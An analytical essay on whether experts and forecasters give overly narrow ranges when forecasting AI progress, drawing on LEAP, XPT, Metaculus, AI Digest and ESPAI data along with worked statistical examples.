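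LEAP, the monthly panel of AI experts, gives its members a financial reason not to narrow their ranges just to sound informative. If an expert gives *q* as the 25th percentile and the true value is *x*, the penalty is proportional to 0.75(*q* − *x*) when *q* is too high and 0.25(*x* − *q*) when it is too low, so an overestimate is penalized three times as heavily as an equal underestimate. Experts minimize their expected penalty by choosing the *q* that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below. For the 75th percentile, the two weights are swapped. Misreporting either percentile therefore lowers an expert's expected earnings. But the payment can't correct a range that is narrow because the expert sincerely underestimates the uncertainty. Soll, Palley and colleagues argue that people realize they lack knowledge but don't spread their probability widely enough to reflect this.

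Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen reported in 2005 that people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence. When asked afterward how likely "90%" ranges were to contain the answer, people sometimes said 50% or less. Many people seem to choose a range that feels reasonable and never adjust it to the percentage. If so, a survey that asks for 90% ranges will find much more overprecision than one that asks the same people for 50% ranges.

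Soll and Klayman also pointed out that inconsistency in the width of people's ranges lowers their hit rates. Suppose someone's errors follow a bell curve, and half of their 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but the hit rate is only 79%, because the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain. Soll and Klayman concluded that this inconsistency was only a small part of the problem, and that people's ranges were sometimes just 40% as wide as good calibration required.

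Overprecision may not be a stable trait. In a poster on baseball forecasts, puzzles and weight guessing, Li (2024) reports that different measures of precision correlate with one another less than they should, and that whether overprecision is stable across tasks may depend on how people are asked. An expert who gives 90% ranges that are too narrow in one AI survey could therefore give adequate quartiles in another, so each survey needs its own test for overprecision.

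### A test that needs no outcomes

Carlini's reader survey asks for a low and a high value with 90% confidence and no middle estimate, which is the format most likely to produce narrow ranges. The survey also allows a useful test before anyone knows the answers.

Suppose five people give 90% ranges for the same score: 10 to 20, 15 to 30, 25 to 50, 40 to 80 and 60 to 90. No score lies inside more than two of these ranges, so at least three ranges must miss the true score, whatever it is. In general, the hit rate on a question is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so it cannot exceed the largest share that contains any single value. To find this upper bound, a researcher can move along the scale from left to right, adding one to a count at the lower end of each range and subtracting one just past the upper end. The bound is the highest count divided by the number of people.

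Carlini asked readers a question about competitive programming and told them to give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. No value lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half were certain to miss, whatever the answer turned out to be.

A single question is weak evidence of overprecision, because calibrated people can all miss the same question. Suppose a hundred people give 90% ranges for ten questions. Everyone is right on nine of them, and a surprise makes everyone wrong on the tenth. Each person is right exactly 90% of the time, as they should be. But if their ranges on the tenth question were scattered, a researcher who looked only at that question would wrongly conclude that they were all overprecise.

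Calibrated people miss 10% of the time in the long run. If at least half of them miss on some fraction *f* of the questions, those questions alone produce an overall miss rate of at least *f*/2, so *f* can't be more than 20%. A result like the one for competitive programming could therefore turn up on as many as one question in five even if everyone were perfectly calibrated.

The same shortfall on every question would be stronger evidence of overprecision than a shortfall on one. Carlini's survey has about 15 questions that ask for ranges. If the bound were half or less on all of them, the respondents' hit rate would be at most 50% no matter what happened, so they would have been overprecise on this set. A bound of half or less on just four questions would keep the overall hit rate below 90%, even if everyone were right on the other 11. A shortfall that small could still be bad luck, especially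 if the questions all depend on how fast AI advances, but a 50% hit rate across varied questions would be very hard to explain as bad luck.

The test can show that ranges are too narrow, but it can't show that they are wide enough, because overlap only measures how much people agree with one another. If everyone gave the same range of 40 to 45, the bound would be 100%, but everyone would be wrong if the truth were 60.

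Carlini's respondents were also unpaid volunteers, not a sample of experts, and they chose which questions to answer. Some may have rushed, misread the units or typed something as a joke, and such scattered answers lower the bound without reflecting what people believe. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain the programming result by itself. If a fraction *s* of the answers were serious and 90% of those shared some value, the bound would be at least 0.9*s*, which is no higher than 50% only if at least 44% of the answers were careless. A mixture of carelessness, a real split of opinion and some overprecision is more plausible.

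### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

LEAP has a carefully chosen panel of experts. Murphy and colleagues compare how uncertain each expert is with how much the experts disagree. For each question, they fit a smooth curve to the three percentiles that each expert gives. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities bounded on only one side. They then combine the curves into a pooled distribution. Drawing a value from it is the same as picking an expert at random and then drawing a value from that expert's curve.

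The pooled distribution is wide if each expert is uncertain, if the experts disagree, or both. Its variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation, divides exactly into these two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The total variance in forecasts combines each forecaster's own uncertainty (within-forecaster variance) and disagreement among forecasters (between-forecaster variance). Across all the questions that let experts state a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variance to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. For members of the public, only 37% comes from uncertainty within individuals.

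When asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist, the experts differ from one another by about as much as a typical expert allows for being wrong. For 2030, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance comes from within individual experts' distributions. A typical expert's own standard deviation is therefore about 16 points, while the experts' means have a standard deviation of about 15. The raw answers, which don't depend on fitted curves, show a similar pattern. The middle half of the experts' central estimates runs from 9% to 30%, and the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%.

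On this question, disagreement among the experts grows faster than their individual uncertainty as they forecast further ahead. For 2025, the typical expert's standard deviation is about 4.6 points and the spread among means is about 3.4. By 2030, individual uncertainty is about 3.5 times as large and disagreement about 4.5 times as large. This would fit the New York Fed's finding that economists underestimate how much can change over longer periods. The pattern doesn't hold for the experts' forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI. There, the within-forecaster share is 41% for both 2027 and 2030 and rises to 48% for 2040.

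One argument for overprecision is that experts who have no reason to think they are better informed than the rest of the panel should take seriously the possibility that any of the others is right. Each expert's distribution should then be about as wide as the pooled one. A typical expert's variance is 49% of the pooled variance, so their standard deviation would have to be about 1.43 times as large (1/√0.49). By the same reasoning, the standard deviation for a typical member of the public would have to be 1.64 times as large.

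### Could private information explain the split?

One reply is that experts may know different things. Suppose a benchmark score will be 50, plus or minus 10 points depending on whether enough computer chips arrive, and plus or minus another 10 depending on whether a new training method works. The two outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. Ann knows only whether the chips will arrive, and Ben knows only whether the method will work.

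If Ann knows the chips will arrive, she expects a score of 60, with equal chances of 50 and 70. If Ben knows the method will fail, he expects 40, with equal chances of 30 and 50. Both have used their information perfectly, but their means are 20 points apart, and half of the pooled variance comes from their disagreement, much as in LEAP. If they widened their ranges to match the pooled distribution, they would be less confident than their accuracy warrants.

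Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated forecast. They present the pooled distribution as a description of the experts' views, not as the best available prediction. The factor of 1.43 therefore doesn't measure how overprecise the experts are.

But private information can't excuse any amount of disagreement. On each question, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of the panel's mean plus the between-forecaster variance. If experts are calibrated, their average squared error over many questions should match the variance they state. It follows that, over many questions:

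within-forecaster variance = squared error of the panel's mean + between-forecaster variance

A squared error can't be negative, so the within-forecaster variance of calibrated experts must, on average, be at least as large as the between-forecaster variance. Ann and Ben satisfy this condition. When their information points in opposite directions, the two variances are equal and the mean of their estimates is exactly right. When it points in the same direction, they agree but are both off by 10 points. Over many such questions, two-thirds of the total variance is within-forecaster variance.

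The LEAP experts' 49% is right at the limit. Taken at face value, it means the experts can be calibrated only if their disagreements cancel out enough that the panel's mean is almost exactly right on question after question. Otherwise, their ranges are too narrow. Widening them by a factor of 1.43 would be correct if the mean typically missed by as much as an individual expert now expects to miss. The widening needed therefore depends on how accurate the panel's mean is, which we can measure only with resolved forecasts.

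The limit is only approximate for LEAP. The experts give no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the tails of the fitted curves are extrapolated, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there. If the experts' actual beliefs have fatter tails than the curves, their share of the variance is higher than 49%. A few people with extreme estimates can also greatly increase the variance between forecasters. The questions are few and related, so the result could partly be due to chance.

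For the public, 37% is well below the limit. Even if the mean of the public's estimates were always exactly right, the typical person's standard deviation would have to be 30% larger for the group to be calibrated. Some of the public's disagreement may come from misread questions. Murphy and colleagues removed 35 members of the public for low effort, and they dropped a question about AI in schools from their analysis because people had interpreted it in opposite ways. Still, misunderstandings would have to explain a good part of the disagreement to bring the public within the limit.

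Experts' disagreements also may not come mainly from private information. All panelists receive the same background data for each question, and several have skipped questions on which they had inside information. If computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each had different information, their forecasts would probably differ by group. But Murphy and colleagues found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts within each group could still have different information, but it seems at least as likely that they interpret the same evidence differently.

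Private information can cause overprecision if people trust it too much. For example, an AI forecaster might have private information about chips but forget how much depends on the training method. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas find that professional economic forecasters revise their forecasts too strongly, and they can explain the pattern by assuming that forecasters are overconfident in their own information. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separate the public signals available to forecasters from the rest of their revisions and reach a similar explanation.

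### More uncertainty about the economy

Experts appear much less overprecise in a study of AI's effects on the US economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, as well as AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast growth, employment and inequality. Among the economists, about 80% of the variance comes from their uncertainty in their own forecasts rather than from disagreement with each other.

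The table compares the two studies. The last column gives the factor by which the typical person's standard deviation would have to grow to match the pooled distribution's.

| Forecasts | Share of variance within forecasters | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, all range questions | 49% | 1.43 |
| LEAP public, all range questions | 37% | 1.64 |
| LEAP experts, driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 53% | 1.37 |
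| LEAP experts, AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2030 | 41% | 1.56 |
| Economists, GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 1.09 |
| Economists, labor force participation, 2030 | 88% | 1.06 |
| Economists, labor force participation, 2050 | 60% | 1.29 |

What is being forecast probably explains much of the difference. Economists have decades of growth data and many official projections, so their central estimates are close together. The middle half of their median forecasts for annual growth around 2030 runs only from 2% to 3%, while the typical economist's own 80% range runs from about 1% to 4%. Nobody has a comparable history for the share of drug sales that comes from AI. The economists' disagreement also grew when they forecast employment in 2050 and had to imagine how AI might change it.

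The methods also differ. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, so less of the tails has to be guessed than with LEAP's quartiles. They also removed answers that contradicted each other. This probably raised the within-forecaster share, because giving too narrow an overall range was one reason for removal.

The contradiction arises because the study asked people about growth twice. They gave an overall range, then a probability and a range for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Suppose someone expects 3% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point and therefore a variance of 1. They give the rapid scenario a 20% chance and expect 6% growth if it happens, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario alone adds 0.2 × (3² + 2²), or 2.6, to the overall variance. The other scenarios can't bring the total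 back down to 1, because they can't add a negative amount. The person must either widen the overall range or change their forecast for rapid progress.

Between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions failed this test, depending on the question and the year. The public tended to fail more often and superforecasters less often. Like the overlap test, this one works without outcome data, and it can identify individuals who fail. Karger and colleagues caution that some failures could come from the curves they fitted rather than from respondents' beliefs. Still, the failures suggest that a sizable minority of people gave an overall range without fully accounting for a scenario they considered possible.

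The economists who passed may still be miscalibrated, because a high within-forecaster share, like a high overlap, doesn't rule out a shared error. If they all relied on the same history, they could agree closely on a central estimate, state moderate uncertainty around it, and all be wrong if AI changed the economy much more than past technologies did. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, and even in that scenario the typical economist's 80% range for growth around 2030 ends at 5.5%. Readers who expect explosive growth will think that upper end is too low, but the variance calculation doesn't show whether they are right.

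### Ranges for the arrival of AGI

Experts often give very wide ranges for when AI will match humans in all areas. A LEAP survey from April and May 2026 defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median answers gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

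Those quartiles already cover 26 years, but they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Someone who held all these median views would have a 60% range from 2039 to 2100. Their 90% range would start earlier and end at some unknown date in the next century or later. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert holds exactly this combination, but such a typical range is hard to call narrow. Some individual researchers have given timelines that span more than a century.

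A published curve can be wide even when each forecaster's own range is narrow. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts of ESPAI, the large survey of AI researchers, have to make judgments both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they aggregate the curves. If they average the curves, the result will be wide even when every researcher is nearly certain, as long as they are certain of different decades, so a wide average is not evidence against individual overprecision. LEAP's quartiles are better evidence, because each one is the median of what experts said about their own uncertainty.

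Even wide ranges can be too narrow or in the wrong place. If AGI arrived in 2030, it would fall outside the 60% range above, but this alone would be weak evidence of overprecision, because that forecast gives a 20% chance of AGI before 2039. Many related forecasts missing in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

The form of the question may explain part of the difference between these timelines and forecasts of benchmark scores or drug sales. LEAP first asked experts whether AGI would arrive this century, which made them consider a very long wait before they named a year. Experts forecasting a benchmark score for 2027 have a recent value and a familiar trend to work from, which makes it easy to give a narrow range. The same expert can therefore give a wide range for the date of AGI and too narrow a range for next year's figures.

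## How have AI forecasts fared once the answers were known?

Forecasters can miss the truth because of bias, a tendency to err in one direction, or because of overprecision, which makes them miss too often in either direction. Suppose Cora and Dan each give 80% ranges for hundreds of benchmark scores, but each person's ranges contain only 60% of the scores. Cora's ranges are the right width but all one standard deviation too low. Dan's are centered correctly but only two-thirds as wide as they should be. If the errors follow a bell curve, 39% of the scores land above Cora's ranges and 1% below, while 20% land above Dan's and 20% below.

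Cora should move her ranges up, and Dan should widen his. To tell which correction a forecaster needs, a researcher has to know at what percentile of the forecast each true score fell. If a forecaster is calibrated, the true scores are spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile, but they cluster near the top of Cora's forecasts and at both ends of Dan's.

Like a hit rate, this test needs many independent questions. Otherwise, a single discovery could make even a calibrated forecaster look like Cora. Bias doesn't fully excuse Cora's misses, because she learned only afterward that her ranges were too low. If she had no good reason beforehand to be sure how fast AI would advance, she should have given wider ranges that allowed for faster progress.

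### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and the other two test computer vision. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the top scores as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025 and competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

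| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2, on recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the four results were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss at least two of them about 5% of the time. That is some evidence that these forecasters were poorly calibrated, but both misses were on tests of language models, which tend to improve together. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. The limit probably doesn't explain the miss on MATH, since Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had not reached it on that question.

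Luck with the deadline mattered more. The record of 50.3% on MATH came out on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MMLU score was again far outside Hypermind's distribution. But Steinhardt had registered personal forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, did slightly better. These forecasters could learn from the surprising results of 2022, and two results can't establish that anyone is calibrated, but they do show that a careful person could have given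 a reasonable range for that year's progress.

Later writers have sometimes made this record sound worse than it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment as finding that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt described the first round on Hypermind that way. Steinhardt's 2022 impression that experts were doing even worse came from informal conversations, and Steinhardt became more optimistic about experts after comparing their formal forecasts in 2023.

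### The XPT's four surprises

The formal expert forecasts in that comparison came from the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had given to four AI results. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last result is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

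| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean either tail or bin probabilities. A tail probability is the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, so a low number means the forecaster expected less progress. A bin probability is the chance of a score in a band around the real one. Even an excellent forecaster gives a narrow band a low probability, just as a good weather forecaster gives a low probability to a high of exactly 71 degrees.

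Other XPT figures suggest that these are tail probabilities, at least for MATH. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. They therefore put 45% of their probability on the 15 points in between, or about 3% per point, so a bin with a probability of 21.4% would have to be around seven points wide. The institute also presents the low numbers as signs that participants underestimated progress, which makes sense only if they are tail probabilities. This is still an inference, and if the numbers are for bins, they are much weaker evidence of surprise and the calculations below don't apply. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so a bin there might be the single year 2025.

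If the numbers are tail probabilities and the four results are independent, the chance of results at least this good on all four is the product of the four probabilities. For superforecasters, that is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. For experts, it is about 1 in 500.

These odds overstate how surprising the results were, because the product of four probabilities is small even when the forecasts are good. If every result had matched the forecasters' median exactly, the product would have been 1 in 16. A correction devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the chance that a calibrated forecaster would get a product at least this small. That chance is about 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts, and the experts' figure is well within the range of ordinary bad luck.

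The results were not independent, either, since all four depended on better language models. If a single surprise, such as faster progress in these models, explains all four, the chance of them all happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Judging the forecasters by their worst question still makes them look worse than they were. The institute's averages over the four questions are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, and anyone who makes many forecasts will often see things happen that they gave a 25% chance.

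The superforecasters do seem to have underestimated AI progress, which looks more like Cora's problem than Dan's. On the tail reading, all four results were above both groups' medians, but the experts' 90% ranges would have contained all four, and the superforecasters' would have contained three. The superforecasters' 80% ranges would have contained only one, because the MATH and MMLU results were just above their 90th percentiles. Four related questions are too few to show whether these ranges would also have been too narrow if centered correctly.

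In 2023, Steinhardt suspected that the XPT experts had been "overconfident in the tails". The XPT had asked about 2024, so he didn't have the results yet and compared the experts' 95th percentiles with a newer Metaculus forecast. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that the MMLU score would. For the superforecasters' 95th percentiles, the chances were 25% and 50%. The comparison was a sensible early warning, but if the institute's figures are tail probabilities, neither score exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

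The superforecasters had also improved their forecasts during the tournament. At first, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, even though an AI system called Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time. Their original range would have failed within a year. That failure would have come from using an old number, though it could be mistaken for a general habit of giving narrow ranges.

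### Climate technology and simple rules

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times.

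So general pessimism about technology can't explain the AI results. Overprecision would produce errors in opposite directions on different subjects, but these are errors in medians, and a median can be far off even when the range around it is wide enough to include the outcome. An expert who expected 0.60 million tons but gave a 10% chance to 0.01 million or less was wrong without being overprecise.

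The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to participants' views on extinction.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend-extending rule.

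This comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple rules. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted a score of about 7% if applied before Minerva and about 50% if applied after. The overall result doesn't show that a simple rule would have worked for AI, but it does suggest that forecasters should check their reasoning against the trend.

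### Sixty-nine questions on Metaculus

A larger set of forecasts allows a proper test for bias. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. For each question, Prieto found the true value's percentile in the Metaculus forecast, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress.

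Taken together, the percentiles were compatible with an even spread, so they showed no sign of an overall bias. But benchmark scores rose faster than the forecasts implied, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate AI therefore depends on which of these measures is examined. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are good proxies for AI progress, since the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

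One of Prieto's findings does suggest overprecision. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it should fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The forecasts that were too high were therefore often much too high relative to their stated uncertainty. A large excess of true values below the 10th percentile is hard to reconcile with an even spread over all the percentiles, but with 69 questions, Prieto's test could easily miss a moderate excess.

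By contrast, an earlier Metaculus series on AI, which included 23 resolved yes-or-no questions, gives weak evidence that forecasters were underconfident. Their forecasts scored 0.48 on Prieto's measure, where 1 means calibrated and higher values mean that probabilities are too extreme. The 95% interval was about 0.15 to 1.00.

Both sets consist of combined forecasts, whose ranges can be wide enough even if most individuals' ranges are too narrow. Testing individuals for overprecision requires collecting and scoring each person's ranges.

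### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, let respondents add an 80% range to each numerical forecast in its survey about 2025. The survey drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter, and the research group Epoch AI published the results. The first five questions in the table are about benchmarks. The sixth is about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the last is about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

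| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
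| Public concern | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Of the 906 valid ranges, about 77% contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80%. The hit rate was about 81% on the benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions. These forecasters were much better calibrated than the people in the psychology experiments described earlier.

But the 906 ranges were scored against only seven outcomes. Counting each question as one observation also gives an average hit rate of about 77%, but with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 87%, even if the questions are independent. That is consistent with mild overprecision, but not with the severe kind found in many experiments. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the hit rate may be based on the older figure. Leaving OSWorld out would lower the overall rate to 76%.

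Between 35% and 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid range. They may have been more careful than the others, or more aware that ranges tend to be too narrow. The respondents were also unusual as a group. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will forecast well when progress is fast, but its ranges might often miss the outcome in a slow year.

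The medians also seem a little more accurate than the reasoning behind them justified. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The nearly perfect overall median combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high.

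Revenue forecasts were the furthest off, with a median about half the true figure, although the respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. They had started from $4.7 billion, a figure based partly on August 2024 data, but the true value at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting value would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The old starting point therefore explains only part of the error, and more than 40% of the ranges were too narrow or too low to allow for the rest.

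People instead overestimated public concern, with a median forecast more than three times the true value. They also overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publicizing high cybersecurity scores. These errors don't suggest one consistent bias. The better hit rates on benchmarks may reflect better data, since people can see a benchmark's past scores but have much less information for forecasting revenue or public opinion.

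### The mathematics of 2026

The most dramatic test so far involves the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. By mid-2025, mathematicians had solved only one. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

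In 2025, LEAP panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

Events that experts give a 10% chance should happen sometimes, so a single one can't show that the experts are miscalibrated, but it is some evidence that they are. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that such events happen 10% of the time and that they happen 30% of the time. If one happens, the 30% rate becomes three times as likely as the 10% rate, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

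Even this overstates the evidence if the observer picked the question because the result was surprising. The panel has answered many questions, and people rarely write about the unlikely events that didn't happen. A fair test would collect all the events that experts gave about a 10% chance and count how many occurred. The two proofs also don't count as separate surprises, since a general jump in AI's mathematical ability could explain both.

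The event the experts were forecasting may not have happened yet. The LEAP question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and a panel of mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Even a correct published proof doesn't meet these conditions by itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* presents forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. Mayland notes that the Clay Institute considers a problem solved only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Under that rule, a "yes" by the end of 2027 would have required a proof by the end of 2025. Mayland gave a "yes" by then a 2% chance, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80%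 for 2040.

The 2% was therefore a forecast about an institution's rules, though on its own it could easily be mistaken for doubt about AI. Other panelists also cited the rules, so some of the low forecasts for 2027 can't count as failures to foresee how well AI would do at mathematics. It is unclear how many, because panelists gave their reasons in free text and interpreted the question differently.

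The experts' forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, a quarter gave 20% or more, and a tenth gave at least 44.5%. If "practically excluded" means 3% or less, about a quarter had practically excluded a "yes" by the end of 2027. The share who had excluded an AI solution itself must be smaller, unless many gave higher numbers only because they overlooked the two-year rule or expected the organizers to interpret it loosely.

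Some experts did doubt that AI could do the mathematics. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all, and several panelists thought it would take entirely new kinds of AI system. But others cited a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The doubters may have been right about the AI of 2025, but anyone who gave a very low probability because of its limits was too sure that the AI of 2026 would share them.

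Older forecasts had put success much further away. Grace and colleagues found that the AI researchers in ESPAI 2023, taken together, gave even odds that AI would solve a problem of this kind within 27 years, but it took about three. The median date doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an early success was. If the chance were the same every year, even odds over 27 years would imply a 7% chance within the first three (1 − 0.5^(3/27)). A researcher who expected the chance to rise as AI improved would have given less than that, and one who was very unsure about the pace might have given more. The result was therefore roughly as surprising under this forecast as under LEAP's 10%, even though the 27-year estimate looks much further off.

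Many of the readers who answered Carlini's questionnaire also expected that AI would not resolve any famous conjecture. A reader whose best guess was zero still allowed for what happened if their 90% range went up to two, but not if it ended at zero.

The LEAP forecasts for 2030 will be a clearer test, because proofs published in 2026 can satisfy the two-year rule in 2028. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave at least 50%. If the Clay Institute accepts either proof in time, the first group's Brier penalties will be at least 0.81 and the second group's at most 0.25.

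## Do answers change when the same thing is asked in another way?

Researchers can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, but they can test for framing effects right away. They divide respondents at random, ask each group the same question in a different way and compare the answers. Random groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording or format is responsible.

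Grace and colleagues built several of these comparisons into ESPAI, their survey of AI researchers. They found large effects, which they count as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, because an answer that depends on a seemingly unimportant choice of words is a poor guide to the truth. The figures below come from the 2023 edition. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

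### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities.

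Both groups read the same definition, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their published date of 2047. Using only fixed probabilities would have given 2040, and using only fixed years would have given 2057.

People may have taken cues from the numbers printed in the question. Someone asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years might write 10%, 30% and 60% because those look like a sensible progression, and might write much the same for 15, 30 and 60 years. Someone who has to supply the years may choose a round number such as 10 or 20. The curves the researchers fitted to the answers could also account for part of the gap.

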